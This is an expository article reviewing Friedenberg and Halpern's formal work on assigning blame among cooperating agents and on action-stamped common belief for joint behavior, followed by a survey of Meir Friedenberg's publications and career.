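Marginal contribution gives good incentives but assigns no blame when two agents have to cooperate, the same problem as in the fishermen example. Average participation never assigns more blame than the total. Unlike the Shapley value, it also satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves most of the blame unassigned when everyone's help is needed. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. The Shapley value still looks like the better choice for the cases that motivated the 2019 paper, where the harm comes from a failure to coordinate, because it is the only one of the four methods that always accounts for the whole loss.

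They also tested the method when the agents' behavior was uncertain. Applying the Shapley value to an estimate of that behavior as if it were exact typically gave an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. A cautious version assigns each agent the lowest blame consistent with what is known. It never gives an agent too much blame, but the total it assigns shrinks as the evidence gets worse. Costs and beliefs in the 2019 definition are usually estimates too, so a court applying it would face the same choice.

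### Two cars on a snowy road

More recent researchers still use the Shapley value, but to divide different quantities. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes the group measure and its division in a summary of earlier work. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, credit the 2019 paper with showing that a Shapley division of blame has desirable properties, but they use a different model, built for agents that act over several steps.

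In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. For each set of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the chance of a crash if that set behaves as it did and the remaining cars do their best to avoid one. The chance is 1 if both drive on, 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first brakes and 0.12 if both do. The Shapley value gives the first car 0.64 and the second 0.24. The first is more responsible because its braking would have reduced the risk more. The total is 0.88 because a 12% risk would have remained even if both had braked.

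Friedenberg and Halpern's definition gives exactly the same figures if braking and coordination impose no burden and everyone knows these probabilities. It starts from the crash and measures how much each set of cars could have improved the outcome, while Mu and Najib start from careful driving and measure how much worse each set made it. The two calculations agree when averaged over all orders, but they differ once precautions are burdensome. Friedenberg and Halpern then reduce the blame itself, whereas Mu and Najib leave responsibility unchanged and let each agent weigh it against rewards such as a shorter journey when choosing what to do. Mu and Najib's approach separates the causal question from what was reasonable to expect, which makes the numbers easier to check, but it gives no reduction to a driver who could have prevented a crash only at enormous sacrifice.

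### The planned follow-ups

Friedenberg and Halpern planned to test whether a person's marginal contribution affects how much others blame her, alongside their experiment on the difficulty of coordination. They also wanted to extend the definitions to sequences of actions and to legal norms, and suggested looking at penalties in past court cases. No later paper by the two on these topics has been found.

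Halpern also worked on voting experiments without Friedenberg. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments in which people judged members of political committees. One group's ratings of how surprising and how important a vote was predicted how responsible another group held the voter. Importance mattered more for judgments of responsibility, and surprise mattered more for judgments of whether the vote was wrong. The importance result fits the idea that a person's potential contribution affects her blame, but the study concerns votes already cast and does not test how the burden of coordinating affects blame. The study continues research that predates the 2019 paper. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015) found, across 170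 voting situations, that people hold voters more responsible when their votes come closer to being decisive and when they vote against their own party.

The 2019 definition does not treat surprise as a separate factor. A committee member whose party supports the bill would presumably have a lower cost for voting yes, so under the definition she would get more blame for voting no, as member 2 does. That extra blame would come from her costs, though, whereas the participants in these experiments seem to have been judging her character.

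Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study sequences of actions in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They describe the 2019 paper as an extension of blameworthiness to cooperating agents, but build on Chockler and Halpern's measure instead. They discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin who adds poison only after seeing that the antidote is there. A standard definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, although the assassin would not have added poison without it. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for how each agent's choice depends on what happened earlier. When they corrected for such problems in simulated card games, the maximum total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending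 on the method. A version of the 2019 definition for sequences would also have to account for how choices depend on earlier events, because a group's early attempts to coordinate change what its members do later.

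## Joint behavior without common belief, and the record of his later career

In 2019 Friedenberg and Halpern assigned a cost to coordination without modeling how people achieve it. Their next paper on groups, *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, is about what members of a group must believe about one another to act together. It appeared in the proceedings of TARK 2023, held in late June, part of a conference series on rationality and knowledge that Halpern started in 1986.

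Friedenberg and Halpern use "joint behavior" to mean collaboration in which success depends on everyone doing their part. For example, a driver who takes a wrong turn can lead the rest of a caravan astray, and a military helicopter crew that breaks off from its company can leave the others stranded.

### Why theorists asked for common belief

For decades, most theorists of teamwork held that joint behavior requires common belief that everyone will do their part. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), who wrote one of the early formal theories, argued that joint behavior takes more than simultaneous, coordinated actions, because a team must also be aware of the group effort as a whole and care about how it is going. The usual argument for common belief is that I will do my part only if I believe you will do yours. You are in the same position, so I also have to believe that you believe I will do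 mine, and so on.

In the formal version, an agent believes a statement $\psi$ if it is true in every situation she considers possible. $E_G\psi$ means that everyone in group $G$ believes $\psi$, and common belief requires every level at once:

$$C_G\psi \quad\text{holds if}\quad E_G\psi,\ \ E_GE_G\psi,\ \ E_GE_GE_G\psi,\ \dots\ \text{all hold.}$$

The levels are those of common knowledge, except that beliefs can be false.

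The coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses analyzed in 1990, is the standard illustration of how hard this is to reach. Two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may catch. As with the two machines and their receipts, every confirmation must itself be confirmed, so neither general is ever sure enough to attack.

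No exchange of messages, however clever, can bring about an attack that the generals would not have made without it. Suppose some plan led to an attack after four deliveries, and no plan worked with fewer. Whoever sent the fourth message can't tell whether it arrived, so she attacks either way. Her colleague must then attack even without the fourth message, or she would attack alone. So three deliveries would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out any other number of deliveries above zero.

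*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) proves that agents who must act simultaneously need common knowledge of whatever conditions their actions depend on. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, the connection also runs the other way, since a fact becomes common knowledge for all members of a group at the same instant. That is why speaking up in a room works so well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, each student in a class privately knows that the instructor will be late, and this becomes common knowledge when one of them says so aloud.

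### A victory without common belief

Friedenberg and Halpern's counterexample also has two generals and an enemy in a valley, but the generals act a day apart. General Y is too weak to win alone and has to move on. She knows General Z will reach the same hill at noon the next day, on his way back from an exercise. Her training covers this situation, so she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them.

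| Time | General Y | General Z |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Sets the traps, believing that Z will attack tomorrow | Has never heard of this enemy |
| Day 2, 11:30 | Receives a false report of Z's capture and gives up hope | Still knows nothing |
| Day 2, noon | Still believes that there will be no attack | Arrives, hears about the traps and attacks |

The enemy retreats into the traps and loses. Before noon Z has no beliefs about the plan, and from 11:30 onwards Y thinks it has failed. They never both believe at the same time that both will do their part, so they lack even the first level of common belief.

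Friedenberg and Halpern don't define joint behavior at this point, but they hope readers will agree that the generals defeated the enemy jointly under whichever definition they prefer. A follower of Levesque and colleagues could disagree, since Y had given up on the group effort by the time Z attacked. But then the generals didn't need joint behavior in that sense to win, so the practical conclusion still holds.

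### Beliefs at the moment of acting

Y needed the right beliefs when she set the traps, and Z needed them when he attacked. Friedenberg and Halpern's first variant, *time-stamped* common belief, therefore depends only on what each agent believes at a time assigned to that agent. While setting the traps, Y believes that Z will learn of them and attack. On arriving, Z believes that Y set them and that she expected him to believe this, and so on without end. Y changes her mind at 11:30, after her assigned time, so the change does not affect their time-stamped common belief.

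Halpern and Moses had already defined a time-stamped version of common knowledge, in which each agent has the knowledge when its own clock shows a given time, the same for all agents. The 2023 version lets the time differ between agents, and a time can be defined by an event, such as the laying of traps, instead of by a clock.

The generals don't need prior training either. Y could invent the plan on the spot, as long as her message to Z is certain to arrive. She doesn't need Z to confirm receiving it, because Z acts after her and she has nothing left to decide. In the coordinated attack problem, by contrast, each general is waiting for the other.

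A second story shows why one time per agent is too few. The enemy now occupies a town with a river to the east, and Z is due to arrive from the north. Y sets traps to the south, then more to the west, and leaves. She has acted twice, so no single time covers her part. *Action-stamped* common belief deals with this by considering an agent's beliefs whenever she acts towards the group's plan:

- $E^{a}_G\psi$ holds in a given history if every member of $G$ believes $\psi$ at every moment when that member is acting for the group;
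- $C^{a}_G\psi$ holds if $E^{a}_G\psi$, $E^{a}_GE^{a}_G\psi$ and all further levels hold.

Time-stamped common belief is the special case in which each agent has one such moment. The definition also works for a group whose membership changes. For example, firefighters start fighting a fire before anyone knows which crews will follow. Only those who belong to the group when they act need to have the beliefs.

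### In what sense it is necessary and sufficient

Friedenberg and Halpern then try to identify what separates joint behavior from luck. In one example, two incompetent crooks, Jasper and Horace, decide to rob the same bank on the same day without knowing about each other. Each knows about only half of the security systems and disables that half, so between them they disable everything, and both escape with a fortune. Friedenberg and Halpern don't count this as joint behavior, because neither man acted believing that the other would do his part.

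They turn this into a condition called JB. Let $\chi$ be the statement that every member of the group acts whenever he or she is supposed to. JB requires that, in every situation in the model, anyone acting for the group believes $\chi$. Their main theorem is that JB holds exactly when $\chi$ is action-stamped common belief in every situation.

To prove that JB is enough, they trace chains of situations. A chain can start at any situation. Each step goes to a moment in the same history when some member is acting, and then to any situation she considers possible at that moment. By definition, $\chi$ is action-stamped common belief at the start if it is true in every situation that such a chain can reach. The last step of any chain leads to a situation that an acting member considers possible. By JB she believes $\chi$, so $\chi$ is true there. The other direction holds because JB is the first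 level of action-stamped common belief.

The proof doesn't depend on what $\chi$ is about. If members always believe a statement when they act, it is action-stamped common belief at every level. The infinite levels follow because JB applies to every situation in the model, including those that someone merely considers possible. Suppose Y is sure that Z will attack, but thinks he may be a reckless man who would attack without a thought for her traps. She still has good reason to set them. Yet JB fails, because she considers possible a situation in which Z acts without believing that she has done her part. Her own first-level belief was enough to make her act, and the higher levels are necessary only for someone who accepts JB as part of what "joint" means. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge this by saying that the variant is necessary and sufficient "in a sense". Their theorem is unlikely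 to persuade a more thorough sceptic. The Oxford dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge*, for example, argues against the importance of common knowledge and common belief in explaining social behavior.

Belief in this model is also all or nothing. If Y thinks there is a 5% chance that Z will never arrive, she does not believe $\chi$, although the traps may be well worth setting. The 2019 definition of blame used probabilities and could represent her doubt. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that people often cooperate without being sure of each other. They use this point to answer the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, who had also denied that joint action needs common belief, arguing that he was discussing a much broader kind of cooperation. Their reply is fair, but it means the theorem covers only a strict kind of teamwork, and most real rescues and military operations involve some doubt.

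"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning. Action-stamped common belief guarantees that members hold the required beliefs about one another when they act, but those beliefs may be false. Suppose the soldier whom Y leaves behind falls ill and Z marches past. The plan fails, but the condition still holds, because Y had the required beliefs when she acted and Z never acted.

Friedenberg and Halpern agree with earlier theorists that ordinary common belief is necessary when everyone has to act at the same moment, so the coordinated attack problem remains as hard as before.

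### Intentions, games and a late robot

The theorem concerns what members will do and does not restrict what they believe about each other's purposes. Olle Blomberg argued in 2016 that people can act together while wrongly believing that they have different aims, as long as each expects the other to do something useful. Friedenberg and Halpern find his counterexample compelling and consistent with their result. Olivier Roy and Anne Schwenkenbecher proposed "pooled knowledge" as a weaker basis for shared intentions, arguing that some rational member would step in as coordinator. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open when that would produce action-stamped common belief.

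They also expected some readers to find their idea obvious. Game theorists who study games with successive moves usually specify a player's information only at the points where that player moves, so they had in effect been using the idea already. But Friedenberg and Halpern knew of no earlier work that defined or studied it. They left to later research its axioms, how much computation it requires, and how to build systems that rely on it. The paper seems to have drawn no published reply.

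Their practical example is a building that has collapsed in an earthquake. The rescue commander can wait a week for a machine that lifts the whole roof, or send in a team to shore it up so that a robot can remove it piece by piece. The shoring makes it even more dangerous for the team to leave, so they depend on the robot. The commander tells them to expect it in two or three hours, but it takes almost eight. When it arrives, he enters the plan and reports that the shoring is done. A robot that requires common belief would not start, because after such a delay it can't rule out that the people inside have given up on it. Everyone would then wait a week for the roof-lifting machine. A robot that requires only action-stamped common belief would start at once, because the team expected it when they did the shoring.

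This is a good argument against programming machines to require common belief, but a weaker one for the replacement, because the robot acts last. A robot that had no theory of teamwork and only checked that the roof was ready would also begin at once. The beliefs matter more for the team, who have to decide whether to go in before the robot is there.

Friedenberg and Halpern see a similar risk in tests of how well AI systems cooperate. A test that treats common belief as a precondition for cooperation could give low scores to agents that work together well, and so misdirect research.

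### Other papers, degree and later posts

Meir Friedenberg's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists seven conference and workshop papers from 2016 to 2024, and preprints of two of them. He wrote three of the seven papers with Halpern. The earliest, published in 2018 before the blame paper, is about combining the causal judgments of experts who may have different areas of focus.

The two oldest entries without Halpern are on language and mental health. The title of the 2016 paper refers to a "UMD" system for deciding which posts on a mental health forum need attention first. "UMD" probably stands for the University of Maryland. For the 2018 paper, Friedenberg and five colleagues created a dataset for assessing suicide risk from Reddit posts. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's author page, *Meir Friedenberg*, the paper includes what they believed was the first demonstration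 that clinicians can reliably assess risk from social media.

These entries probably belong to the same man, though a bibliography can merge two people with the same name. The 2024 Cornell paper is also on mental health. For *Societal-Scale Human-AI Interaction Design?*, Hwang, Adler and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine designers of systems that combine sensors such as smartwatches with AI for mental healthcare, along with five physicians and 13 patients. The designers wanted platforms that would cover all of a patient's needs, but they relied heavily on one source of data, offered a few kinds of help and measured success with one partial metric at a time. Friedenberg is the third of four authors. Unlike his work with Halpern, the study has no formal model.

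| Year | Paper | Co-authors | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *The UMD CLPsych 2016 Shared Task System* | Hadi Amiri, Hal Daumé III, Philip Resnik | CLPsych (language and clinical psychology) |
| 2018 | *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* | Hal Daumé III, Suraj Nair, Philip Resnik, Han-Chin Shing, Ayah Zirikly | CLPsych |
| 2018 | *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* | Joseph Halpern | KR (knowledge representation) |
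| 2019 | *Towards Formal Models of Blameworthiness* | None | AIES |
| 2019 | *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* | Joseph Halpern | AAAI |
| 2023 | *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* | Joseph Halpern | TARK |
| 2024 | *Societal-Scale Human-AI Interaction Design?* | Daniel Adler, Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang, Qian Yang | CHI (human-computer interaction) |

The 2024 paper is the latest evidence of where he worked. It lists him at Cornell University in Ithaca without naming a department, and the address may date from the paper's submission rather than from the conference that May. He was a student in January 2019, so the dates would fit either a long doctorate or a doctorate followed by a research post at Cornell.

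There is no reliable public record of a thesis title, a completed doctorate or any post after Cornell. The bibliography has no thesis entry, but its page on him dates from January 2025. The Mathematics Genealogy Project doesn't list him either, but its list of Halpern's students ends in 2021, so he would be missing if he finished later.
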